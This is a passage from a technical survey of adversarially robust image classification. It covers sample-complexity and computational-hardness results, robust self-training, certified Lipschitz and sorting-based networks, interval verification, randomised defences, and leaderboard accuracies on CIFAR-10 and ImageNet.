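The classifiers with holes are a problem only for proper learners, so a designer can solve it by allowing predictors outside the hypothesis class. Two of Nakkiran's hypotheses attribute the difficulty of robust learning to other causes. Hypothesis (A) is that the learner has too few examples, and (B) is that finding a robust classifier takes too much computation.

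### A task on which no class helps

Schmidt and colleagues compare two tasks that are equally easy to learn without an adversary. In the first, the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and inputs with label y are normally distributed around yθ, with variance σ² in each of d coordinates. The learner does not know θ, a vector of length √d whose coordinates therefore have a typical size of 1. The adversary can change each coordinate of the input by up to ε.

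The linear classifier with weights θ is accurate and robust. A learner can estimate θ by averaging y·x over its n examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove the following:

- If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability.
- On the order of ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.
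- If σ is a constant times d^(1/4) and θ is random, every learner with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

At a fixed radius, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. With weights from a single example, the score in favour of the correct label has mean 10,000 and standard deviation 2,550, so the error rate on unperturbed inputs is about 0.004%. But an adversary who can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,300, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The weights are mostly noise, and random variation in a new input largely cancels across them, but the adversary can shift every coordinate in the direction that lowers the score. With the true θ as weights, the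 score has the same mean and a standard deviation of 500. The same attack lowers it by only 5,000, so the mean is still ten standard deviations above zero.

The lower bound applies to every hypothesis class because its proof depends only on what a learner can infer from the sample. Let μ be the learner's best estimate of θ. Given the sample, new inputs with label +1 are normally distributed around μ, and those with label −1 around −μ. If no coordinate of μ is larger than ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract μ from the first group and add it to the second. Both groups then have the same distribution given the sample, so no function of the input does better than guessing on average, although someone who knew θ could still tell the groups apart.

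The theorem describes growth with d, and its explicit form is of little use for small images. For σ = d^(1/4)/2 and ε = 0.5, it guarantees a robust error of at least 25% after one example only when d is above about 100,000, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

The additional examples do not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice in this model. The unlabelled inputs cluster around θ and −θ, so they determine θ up to its sign, and the labelled example determines the sign.

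### A task on which the class decides

In the second task, every coordinate of the input is 1 or −1. Coordinate i equals yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise, where θ is a pattern of signs. This is Nakkiran's Construction 1, except that the learner has to discover the pattern. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for a standard error of at most 1%.

For linear classifiers, robustness is expensive here too. Let τ be a constant times d^(−1/4) and ε be below 3τ. Schmidt and colleagues prove that any learner that outputs a linear classifier has an expected robust error of at least 1/2 − γ if it sees fewer than about

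ε²γ²d / log(d/γ)

examples. When ε is of the same order as τ, this is again about √d, up to a logarithmic factor. Above 3τ, no linear classifier has a small robust error, however many examples the learner sees.

Rounding removes the need for extra training data. As in Construction 1, it undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one training example is enough for a robust error of at most 1%.

The table gives approximate robust errors for the averaging learner with d = 10,000, σ = 5 and τ = 0.1.

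| Task and classifier | Radius | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs, linear | 0.5 | above 99.99% | 43% | 0.4% |
| Binary inputs, linear | 0.1 | practically 100% | 54% | 0.2% |
| Binary inputs, rounded first | any below 1 | 0.003% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The first two rows look alike, but changing the hypothesis class makes only the binary task easier. A designer who had tried only linear classifiers could not tell from these error rates whether to collect more data or change the class.

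MNIST resembles the binary task because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with fixed thresholding units, and the network then needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust. The original network could have learned these units, so the change made the hypothesis class smaller. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

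### How robust training can lower accuracy

A shortage of data can also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) give a linear regression example in which the hypothesis class contains a perfect predictor and error is measured as mean squared error.

Suppose the inputs have three uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0, and the correct output is x₁ + x₃. The adversary can add (1, 1, −1) to the input or subtract it, neither of which changes the correct output. The learner sees one training example, (0, 0, 1) with output 1, and picks the smallest weights that fit it, which are (0, 0, 1), so its prediction is off by x₁.

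Robust training adds the perturbed example (1, 1, 0), also with output 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1/2, 1/2, 1), and the prediction is off by (x₁ − x₂)/2. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances of x₁ and x₂, the standard error changes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, so it rises when λ₂ is more than 3λ₁. For λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, it rises from 1 to 2.75. If x₁ is normally distributed, the robust error falls from about 3.6 to 2.75.

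The added example is correct, but it determines only the sum of the first two weights. The learner splits that sum evenly to keep the weights small, so it puts weight on x₂, which is irrelevant and varies a lot. With enough examples to determine every weight, both errors would be 0.

Unlabelled inputs help because they show how much each coordinate varies. *Robust self-training*, a method from earlier work, first trains an ordinary predictor and uses it to label additional inputs. It then trains robustly on all the data. In the example, the weights that fit the training data and resist the adversary have the form (a, 1 − a, 1). With unlimited unlabelled inputs, the method picks the weights of this form whose predictions are closest to the ordinary predictor's. That gives a = 10/11, and both errors fall to 1/11, or about 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression,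 the method's standard error is never higher than the ordinary predictor's, and its robust error equals its standard error.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, rules out poor optimisation as the only cause. It uses a convex loss, so training can always find the best fit. The correct function is a staircase that rounds its input to the nearest integer, and most inputs are integers. From a few examples, ordinary training finds a straight line that is nearly right on all integers. Robust training has to fit flat steps around the training points, and with 40 examples it does badly on the integers in between. With 25,000 examples, it does better than ordinary training. If the correct function is flat, robust training is better at every sample size.

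On CIFAR-10, the 2020 paper compares training methods on the same network architecture. It measures robust accuracy against one 20-step attack with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, so a stronger attack could lower the reported accuracies.

| Training method | Additional unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
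| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images raised both the standard and the robust accuracy of adversarial training without a change of hypothesis class, so the class was not the reason robust accuracy had been only 45.8%. The trade-off remained, though, because adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 percentage points without the additional images and by 4.6 points with them.

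### Robust classifiers that are hard to compute or to find

If robust classifiers exist, finding one may take few examples but a lot of computation. Suppose the true task is one of N possibilities, each with a robust classifier. Bubeck and colleagues prove that robust empirical risk minimisation over these N classifiers needs only on the order of log N examples, but it may have to check all of them. The binary task has 2^d possible sign patterns, so log N is of order d. The bound is too large to be useful on Li and colleagues' random grid, where log N is about 7 billion.

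Bubeck and colleagues then construct a task on which a large class of algorithms needs exponential time. In its simplest version, the inputs cluster along a few hidden directions. Along these directions, inputs with one label are near −1 or 1, equally often, and those with the other are near 0 two thirds of the time and otherwise near √3 or −√3. Both patterns have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard normal distribution, and the inputs are exactly normal in all other directions. Patterns with more clusters match more moments. A classifier that knows the hidden directions is robust because the clusters are separated, but in almost every other direction inputs with either label look the same.

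The proof covers learners that make *statistical queries*, such as gradient descent and logistic regression, which get only approximate averages over the distribution. Such a learner needs exponentially many queries, even to become robust to small perturbations. Bubeck and colleagues make the task easy without an adversary by adding a fragile coordinate that reveals the label, as in Nakkiran's Construction 2. The result requires no unproven assumption, but it does not cover learners that use individual examples in other ways.

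Cryptography can extend such results to all efficient learners. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) give the generator's outputs one label and truly random strings the other. If the generator turns 500 bits into 1,000, fewer than one random string in a billion is within 100 bit flips of any output. A classifier that checks whether a string is within 50 flips of an output is therefore robust to 50 flips, but no efficient classifier does noticeably better than guessing. Degwekar and colleagues get a similar result without cryptographic assumptions. They combine the hard function from Nakkiran's Construction 2 with an error-correcting code, which recovers a message after an adversary flips some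 of the encoded bits.

No learner could output an efficient robust classifier for these tasks, because none exists. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues also wanted a task where one exists but is hard to find, so they used a generator based on the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise the generator's outputs, but recognising them without the primes is infeasible under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is roughly that it is hard to tell which numbers are squares modulo the product.

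They claim the classifier with the primes is both efficient and robust to very large perturbations. Degwekar and colleagues disagree, because the primes help only with unaltered outputs. To undo an attack, the classifier has to try every combination of flips. A string of 1,000 bits has about 500,000 combinations of two flips and more than 10²³ combinations of ten. Whether a faster method exists is an open problem in number theory.

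Degwekar and colleagues avoid this problem with a pseudorandom function, which maps a string x to a bit F(x) that looks random to anyone without a secret key. Inputs with label 0 encode x and F(x) in an error-correcting code, and inputs with label 1 encode x and the opposite bit. An additional bit reveals the label until the adversary erases it. A classifier with the key decodes the string, recomputes F(x) and compares it with the decoded bit, and it tolerates flips in an eighth of the bits. The bound for finite classes implies that about 900 examples are enough to identify a 128-bit key that gives 90% robust accuracy, but the learner would have to search 2¹²⁸ keys. A designer who knew the key could build it into the hypothesis class, which would make learning trivial.

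Their last task is to distinguish the codewords of a random linear code from the same codewords with every bit flipped. If the adversary can flip on the order of √m of a codeword's m bits, an efficient robust classifier exists, but no efficient learner can find it. If the adversary can flip a constant fraction of the bits, there is probably no efficient robust classifier.

| Task | Efficient robust classifier | Assumption |
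|---|---|---|
| Clusters in hidden directions | exists, hard to find | learner makes only statistical queries |
| Average-case hard function with a code | does not exist | none |
| Outputs of a pseudorandom generator | does not exist | pseudorandom generators exist |
| Generator based on two primes | exists for a few flips, hard to find | quadratic residuosity |
| Pseudorandom function with a code | exists, hard to find | one-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to invert) |
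| Random linear code, about √m flips | exists, hard to find | learning parity with noise is hard |
| Random linear code, a constant fraction of flips | does not exist | the same problem stays hard after unlimited study of the code |

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose an efficient robust classifier exists, but one efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner. Then the attacked examples labeled 0 and those labeled 1 have very different distributions that no efficient learner can tell apart, and one-way functions can be built from any such pair. Degwekar and colleagues would find it "very surprising" if image classification could be used to build cryptography, and suggest that some undiscovered algorithm can probably learn robust classifiers for natural tasks.

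This argument covers only extreme hardness, where learners do no better than chance. CIFAR-10 is not that hard, since chance is 10% and robust self-training reached 63.1%. Raising that to 95% could still take an impractical amount of computation, even if the difficulty had no use in cryptography.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the training set, the model or the training time.

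| Observation | Class too small | Too little data | Too little computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training error | high, unless the model memorises | low | high, unless the model memorises |
| Gap between robust training and test error | small, unless the model memorises | large | small, unless the model memorises |
| More data | test error levels off at a high value | test error keeps falling | little change |
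| Larger models | test error falls | little change | little change, unless they are easier to train |
| Longer training | little change | little change, or harm from fitting noise | test error falls, if enough training is affordable |

On CIFAR-10, the low robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks seems to come from a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues report that a wide network fitted the whole training set robustly but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images, with 87% standard accuracy. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was about 90%, and the gap between training and test robust accuracy was small. The benefit of adding unlabelled images also fits this explanation. So does early stopping, which Rice, Wong and Kolter found helps adversarial training, because it should make the networks worse if they simply needed more training steps.

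The results of Li and colleagues show that fitting a training set robustly can take far fewer parameters than being robust on the whole distribution. The perfect robust training accuracy therefore does not establish that the class is expressive enough, although Raghunathan and colleagues conclude that it does.

Adding data does not reliably show whether too little data was the problem. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021) prove in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that more data can raise the standard loss of a robustly trained linear model. Suppose a single feature has mean y, where y is the label (1 or -1), and standard deviation 2, and the adversary can change it by up to 1.5. The robust learner uses the feature only if the average product of feature and label in the sample exceeds 1.5 in absolute value. This happens about half the time with one example, but less than 1% of the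 time with 100. With more data, the learner is therefore more likely to ignore a feature that is useful without an attack but unreliable under one. If the adversary's limit is slightly below the size of the feature's mean, the standard loss falls, rises, then falls again as data is added. A researcher who tried only a few sample sizes could see only the rise and wrongly conclude that too little data was not the problem.

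Changing only the network size or only the number of examples can also hide the fact that both are too small. On the random grid, a larger network trained on the same examples only memorises them, while a network of fixed size eventually can't store all the examples added. Robust test error falls substantially only if both increase.

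## Model families designed for robustness

Besides collecting data or enlarging the network, a designer can restrict the hypothesis class to networks whose robustness is easy to guarantee. This removes many fragile networks but may also remove accurate or robust ones.

### A guaranteed radius from the margin

A network that chooses among several labels computes a score for each and picks the highest. Its margin at an input is the difference between the two highest scores. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the guarantee is that no perturbation smaller than

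c · margin / L

can change the predicted label, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The constant c is 1/√2 for Euclidean distance and 1/2 for the ℓ∞ norm.

Suppose L = 1 for Euclidean distance and the scores for "cat", "dog" and "frog" are 2.1, 1.5 and 0.3. The margin is 0.6, so the prediction stays "cat" under every Euclidean perturbation smaller than 0.6/√2, or about 0.424. Computing this radius takes one pass through the network.

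The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a designer can keep it at or below 1 by limiting each layer's constant to 1. Ordinary networks have finite Lipschitz constants too, but computing them exactly is NP-hard, and the product of the layers' constants is usually far too large to give a useful certified radius.

### The same boundary with a smaller margin

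Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 does not make networks worse classifiers. If a network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L has Lipschitz constant 1 and gives each input the same label as g, so the two networks have the same standard and robust errors. The best score for a given boundary is the signed distance to it, such as ‖x‖ − 2 on the two circles, because the guaranteed radius then equals the true distance.

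Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. This is consistent with the law of robustness because such a fit can have tiny margins.

The loss function may partly explain the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks. With the usual cross-entropy loss and two labels, raising a correct score from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.19, while turning a wrong score of −0.1 into a correct 0.1 lowers it by only 0.10. Training therefore favours wide margins on easy examples over correct labels on hard ones. Multiplying the scores by a large constant inside the loss reverses this. With a suitable constant, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images.

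Zhang and colleagues prove that, on some datasets, common Lipschitz designs can guarantee robustness in the ℓ∞ norm only at radii that shrink as the input dimension d grows. Their theorem covers networks in which the absolute weights of each unit add up to at most 1 and the activation function acts on each unit separately, as ReLU does. One example is the logical OR of d bits on the points from Kim and colleagues' width bound, with the origin labelled 0 and the d unit vectors labelled 1. The distance-based classifier is robust on these points at every radius below 1/2, but no network covered by the theorem can guarantee a radius above 1/(2d), which is about 0.0006 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The same limit holds for AND, majority, parity and every other non-constant function that depends only on the number of 1s, each with a suitable dataset.

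For OR, the proof uses the d moves from the origin to each unit vector. Move i changes a first-layer unit by at most the absolute value of its weight on coordinate i, so the unit's changes over all d moves total at most 1. Each unit in the next layer combines these changes with weights that also total at most 1, so the changes in the final score total at most 1 as well. Some move therefore changes the score by at most 1/d. The score must change sign on that move, so it is within 1/(2d) of zero at one end.

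The two results are compatible because Béthune and colleagues' argument concerns the boundary, while this theorem concerns the margin. For two bits, consider a network that computes (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₁ − x₂)/2, takes their absolute values, and outputs half their sum minus 1/4. This equals

max(|x₁|, |x₂|)/2 − 1/4.

The classifier's boundary is a square at distance 1/2 from all three data points, so it is as robust as possible. But its score on the data is only −1/4 or 1/4, so the Lipschitz bound of 1 guarantees a radius of 1/4. Using the true Lipschitz constant, 1/2, would guarantee the full radius of 1/2. Doubling the output weights would also guarantee it, but would break the limit on the last layer.

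### Sorting activations

A different activation function can remove this loss of margin. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) explain the problem for Euclidean distance in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and the activation is monotone and acts on each unit separately, a score with slope 1 almost everywhere must be linear, so the network cannot compute the signed distance to a curved boundary.

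For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each of its two layers then has a Lipschitz constant of √2. Dividing each layer by √2 to bring its constant down to 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope and therefore half the guaranteed radius.

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with *GroupSort*, which sorts the values within groups of a layer's units. This does not reduce the slope, because sorting only rearranges values. With groups of two, known as MaxMin, the pair (x/√2, −x/√2) becomes (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by √2 gives |x| with its full slope. Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks with norm-limited layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Béthune and colleagues use this class, so their claim also covers margins if the networks can be large enough.

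*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) constructs a network whose size is of order (2√d/η)^(d²−1), where d is the input dimension and η is the approximation error. For η = 0.1, this is about 23,000 in two dimensions and 10¹⁷⁸ in ten. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that a family of residual networks with sorting can approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions with a width of only d + 3.

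In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the sorted groups also matters. Sorting all d coordinates together yields their maximum, which is what OR requires, while MaxMin compares only two values at a time. Zhang and colleagues prove that any MaxMin network with at most log₂ d layers differs from the maximum by at least 1/4 somewhere in the unit cube. For 784 pixels, this applies to networks with nine or fewer layers, and earlier experiments had used at most four. Some Boolean functions require a depth proportional to d, because a MaxMin network that computes a Boolean function can be reduced to a circuit of two-input logic gates, and a shallow circuit has too few gates for most functions.

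In Zhang and colleagues' SortNet, each unit instead computes a weighted sum of all its inputs after sorting them. SortNet generalises an earlier design whose units compute ℓ∞ distances and whose two-layer networks can represent any Boolean function. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, SortNet correctly classified 93.4% of test images with a guarantee of robustness, while the GroupSort network did no better than a trivial classifier.

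### Robust but not provably robust

*Certified accuracy* is the share of inputs that a network labels correctly and for which a verification method can prove robustness. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound. Requiring a proof restricts the hypothesis class to networks that the method can analyse, which excludes some robust networks.

Interval arithmetic is a fast method that computes a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. It ignores how units depend on each other. Suppose the points −2, 0 and 2 have the labels −1, +1 and −1. The score

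1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|

is robust at every radius below 1. For inputs between −r and r, interval arithmetic finds that each ReLU lies between 0 and r, so the score is at least 1 − 2r. The true minimum is 1 − r, because one of the two units is always zero. The method can therefore prove robustness around 0 only for radii below 1/2.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that no ReLU network allows interval proofs of robustness for these three points at every radius below 1. A network that is robust at all those radii must score 0 at both −1 and 1. They show that interval arithmetic then includes 0 in the output range it computes for some interval [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1, so it cannot prove that the score stays positive there.

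Mirman and colleagues present this as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of networks on CIFAR-10, but the theorem excludes only a perfect result. Interval arithmetic is exact for the function

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − a)/(b − a)),

which rises from 0 to 1 between a and b. A network can combine two such steps so that its score rises from −1 to 1 between −1.01 and −0.99 and falls back between 0.99 and 1.01. At any radius below 0.99, the score is constant on the whole ball around each data point, so interval arithmetic proves robustness. More generally, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, cite a theorem that every continuous function on a bounded region has a ReLU approximation for which interval arithmetic is nearly exact. The theorem does not say that such a network is small or that training can find it.

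Each verification method works better on a different network. The network with two steps has a Lipschitz constant of 100, which guarantees a radius of only 0.01, although interval arithmetic proves 0.99. For 1 − |x|, the Lipschitz constant proves the full radius of 1, but interval arithmetic proves only 1/2.

Depth also affects whether robustness can be proved. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart, with alternating labels and scores of exactly 1 and −1. They prove that with nine or more points, no network with one hidden layer allows interval proofs at radius 0.5, although robust networks of this kind exist for any number of points. Networks with two hidden layers can be provably robust because they can use one step for each change of label.

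*Convex relaxations* are more precise because they keep linear relationships between a unit and its inputs. The triangle relaxation is the tightest one that treats each ReLU separately. When x lies between −r and r, it uses the upper bounds (x + r)/2 for ReLU(x) and (r − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). These bounds sum to r, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so this relaxation proves the full radius for 1 − |x|.

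With several inputs, even the triangle relaxation loses precision. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) can be analysed exactly on every box with this relaxation. For the usual form, y + ReLU(x − y), it gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the unit square, where the maximum is 1. Relaxations that treat several units together can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one input, while interval arithmetic can be exact for the monotone ones but not for all convex ones. As with intervals, these limits apply to exact analysis, and approximate versions exist.

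According to Baader and colleagues, the best certified training methods of the time all used interval arithmetic despite its imprecision, because tighter relaxations made the optimisation much harder.

### Choosing a classifier at random

A designer can also combine several classifiers. Suppose an input has the correct label +1, and the adversary can move it to z₁, z₂ or z₃. Each of three classifiers is wrong at one of these points.

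| Classifier | At z₁ | At z₂ | At z₃ | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | wrong | right | right | 1 |
| h₂ | right | wrong | right | 1 |
| h₃ | right | right | wrong | 1 |
| One of the three, chosen at random | wrong 1/3 of the time | wrong 1/3 of the time | wrong 1/3 of the time | 1/3 |
| Majority vote | right | right | right | 0 |

Choosing among the three classifiers at random beats using any single member of the class, as long as the adversary has to pick a point before the draw. An adversary who knows which classifier was drawn always succeeds. Random choice would not help if all three classifiers were wrong at the same point.

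In general, an equal mixture has a robust error no higher than the average of its members' robust errors. If these are 40%, 50% and 60%, the average is 50%, and the mixture beats the best member only if differences between the members' weak points bring its error more than 10 percentage points below that.

The majority vote does even better in this example, but it is a deterministic classifier from a larger class, like the votes that improper learners produce. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) examines what randomness contributes. For two labels and the ordinary definition of robust error, a short calculation shows that some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mixture.

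Let rule k output +1 if at least k of the three classifiers do. Suppose the adversary can reduce the number of correct votes on an input labelled +1 to m, but no lower. The mixture is then wrong with probability 1 − m/3. Rules 1 to m are right and the others are wrong, so the average error of the three rules is also 1 − m/3. The same holds for inputs labelled −1. The mixture's robust error therefore equals the average of the three rules' robust errors, so at least one rule is no worse than the mixture.

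Majority vote is not always the best way to combine classifiers. Suppose each of the three points fools two classifiers instead of one, and all three classifiers are robust on inputs labelled −1. If the two labels are equally common, the robust error is 1/3 for the mixture, 1/2 for the majority vote, and 0 for the rule that outputs +1 when at least one classifier does.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. This is consistent with the calculation because their adversary is penalised for perturbing inputs. If the penalty is more than a third of the value of a mistake, an attack that succeeds one time in three is not worthwhile. The adversary then doesn't attack the mixture in the table but still attacks the rule that requires all three votes,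 so the mixture's error no longer equals the average of the rules' errors.

On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues' randomised defence had 55% accuracy under an attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

Randomised smoothing averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the input and guarantees robustness with high probability. It can take around 100,000 copies per image. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that it cannot give useful ℓ∞ guarantees beyond a radius of order 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 this is 0.018, ignoring constants, which is below the usual radius of 0.031. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for converting classifiers that add noise to their inputs into deterministic ones without losing performance.

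### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that a decade of work on Lipschitz networks has narrowed the gap between certified robustness and the robustness measured by attacks. Some of the highest certified accuracies come from the 1-Lipschitz network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). It uses weight matrices that preserve Euclidean length and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, which also preserve length. The table gives its results for Euclidean perturbations.

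| Dataset | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 with synthetic images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
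| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

These radii are small. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean perturbation of 108/255 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel value by about two of its 255 steps, and a perturbation of 36/255 changes it by less than one step.

On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset, so they added synthetic images.

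On ImageNet at a radius of 1, a separately trained network with 2 billion parameters reached 22.4% certified accuracy, while an earlier network with 51 million parameters reached 14.2%. At a radius of 36/255, the larger network beat the best earlier result by only half a percentage point. That earlier result was 40.7%, from BRONet, a 2025 Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, although BRONet also used synthetic images.

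Hu and colleagues mainly compare their networks with other Lipschitz networks, so their results do not show how much robust accuracy the Lipschitz restriction loses at these radii. Standard accuracy limits this loss, because a network's robust accuracy cannot exceed its standard accuracy. An unrestricted network with 95% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 can therefore be at most about 13 percentage points ahead of the best certified result at 36/255.

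Older results allow a comparison at the same ℓ∞ radius, 8/255 on CIFAR-10. SortNet had a certified accuracy of 40.4%. Raghunathan and colleagues' unrestricted TRADES networks had 55.4% accuracy under attack, or 63.1% with additional images, so the true differences in robust accuracy are at most 15 and 23 percentage points.

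## What experiments on model size and architecture show

The theorems about network size concern artificial or worst-case data. To test whether image classifiers are too small to be robust, researchers train networks of different sizes on the same images and attack them. If a network reaches 60% robust accuracy, its class contains a classifier that robust, unless a stronger attack later lowers the figure. When a trained network is fragile, its class may still contain a robust classifier that training didn't find.

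### Small networks that collapse

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made network size a common explanation for fragility. Their adversary used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss and keeps the total change within the radius. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They doubled these numbers four times, up to 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units.

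Even small networks learned to recognise digits with ordinary training, but they gave every image the same label after adversarial training at a radius of 0.3. A network of the largest size reached 98.8% standard accuracy and 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robustness needs "significantly larger capacity" than accuracy. The images and the adversary stayed the same throughout, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the hypothesis class, although larger networks also use more computation and may be easier to train.

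The loss function could explain part of the collapse. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, about 2.3, whatever the adversary does. Another network might be right on half of the attacked images but give the correct digit a probability of only 1% on the rest. Its average loss is also at least 2.3, so minimising the loss does not favour it over the constant prediction.

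*Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) supports this explanation. It used networks of the same design with a modified adversarial objective, and all of them avoided the collapse except a network half the size of Mądry's smallest, at one setting of the method. The collapse therefore depends on the training objective as well as the hypothesis class. However, a network that avoids it can still be fragile.

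### Ten times the width

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network with a version that had ten times as many filters per layer, and so roughly a hundred times as many weights. The radius was 8/255, and the training images and the attack were again the same for both.

| | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: standard accuracy | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Ordinary training: accuracy under PGD | 0.8% | 3.5% |
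| Adversarial training: standard accuracy | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training: accuracy under PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training: average loss on attacked training images | 1.11 | 0.022 |

The wide network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly. Its loss corresponds to a typical probability of 98% for the correct label, compared with 33% for the narrow network. But width raised accuracy on attacked test images by only 2.1 percentage points, while standard accuracy rose by 7.9. The narrow network was too small to fit the training set robustly, and the wide one had the gap between training and test accuracy that Schmidt and colleagues reported.

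Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks resisted weak, one-step attacks better even after ordinary training. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes that this is real robustness. The wider networks it tested had smaller gradients and withstood gradient-based attacks better, but they did not withstand the optimisation-based attack of Carlini and Wagner. Small gradients can make an attack fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

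### The most robust networks

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, the usual leaderboard for robust image classifiers. They test networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and also accept lower accuracy figures from attacks designed for a particular defence. Many entries are WideResNets, residual networks named after their depth and width, so WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and 16 times the basic number of filters.

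An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed Mądry's network at 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an ordinarily trained WideResNet at 0.00%. The best network trained since then is the WideResNet-94-16 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the newest entry on the leaderboard still dates from 2024.

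| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | the same, with MeanSparse | about 365 million | 93.6% | 75.3% or 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | best non-robust network | varies | 99.5% | not reported |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | about 200 million | 78.9% | 59.6% |
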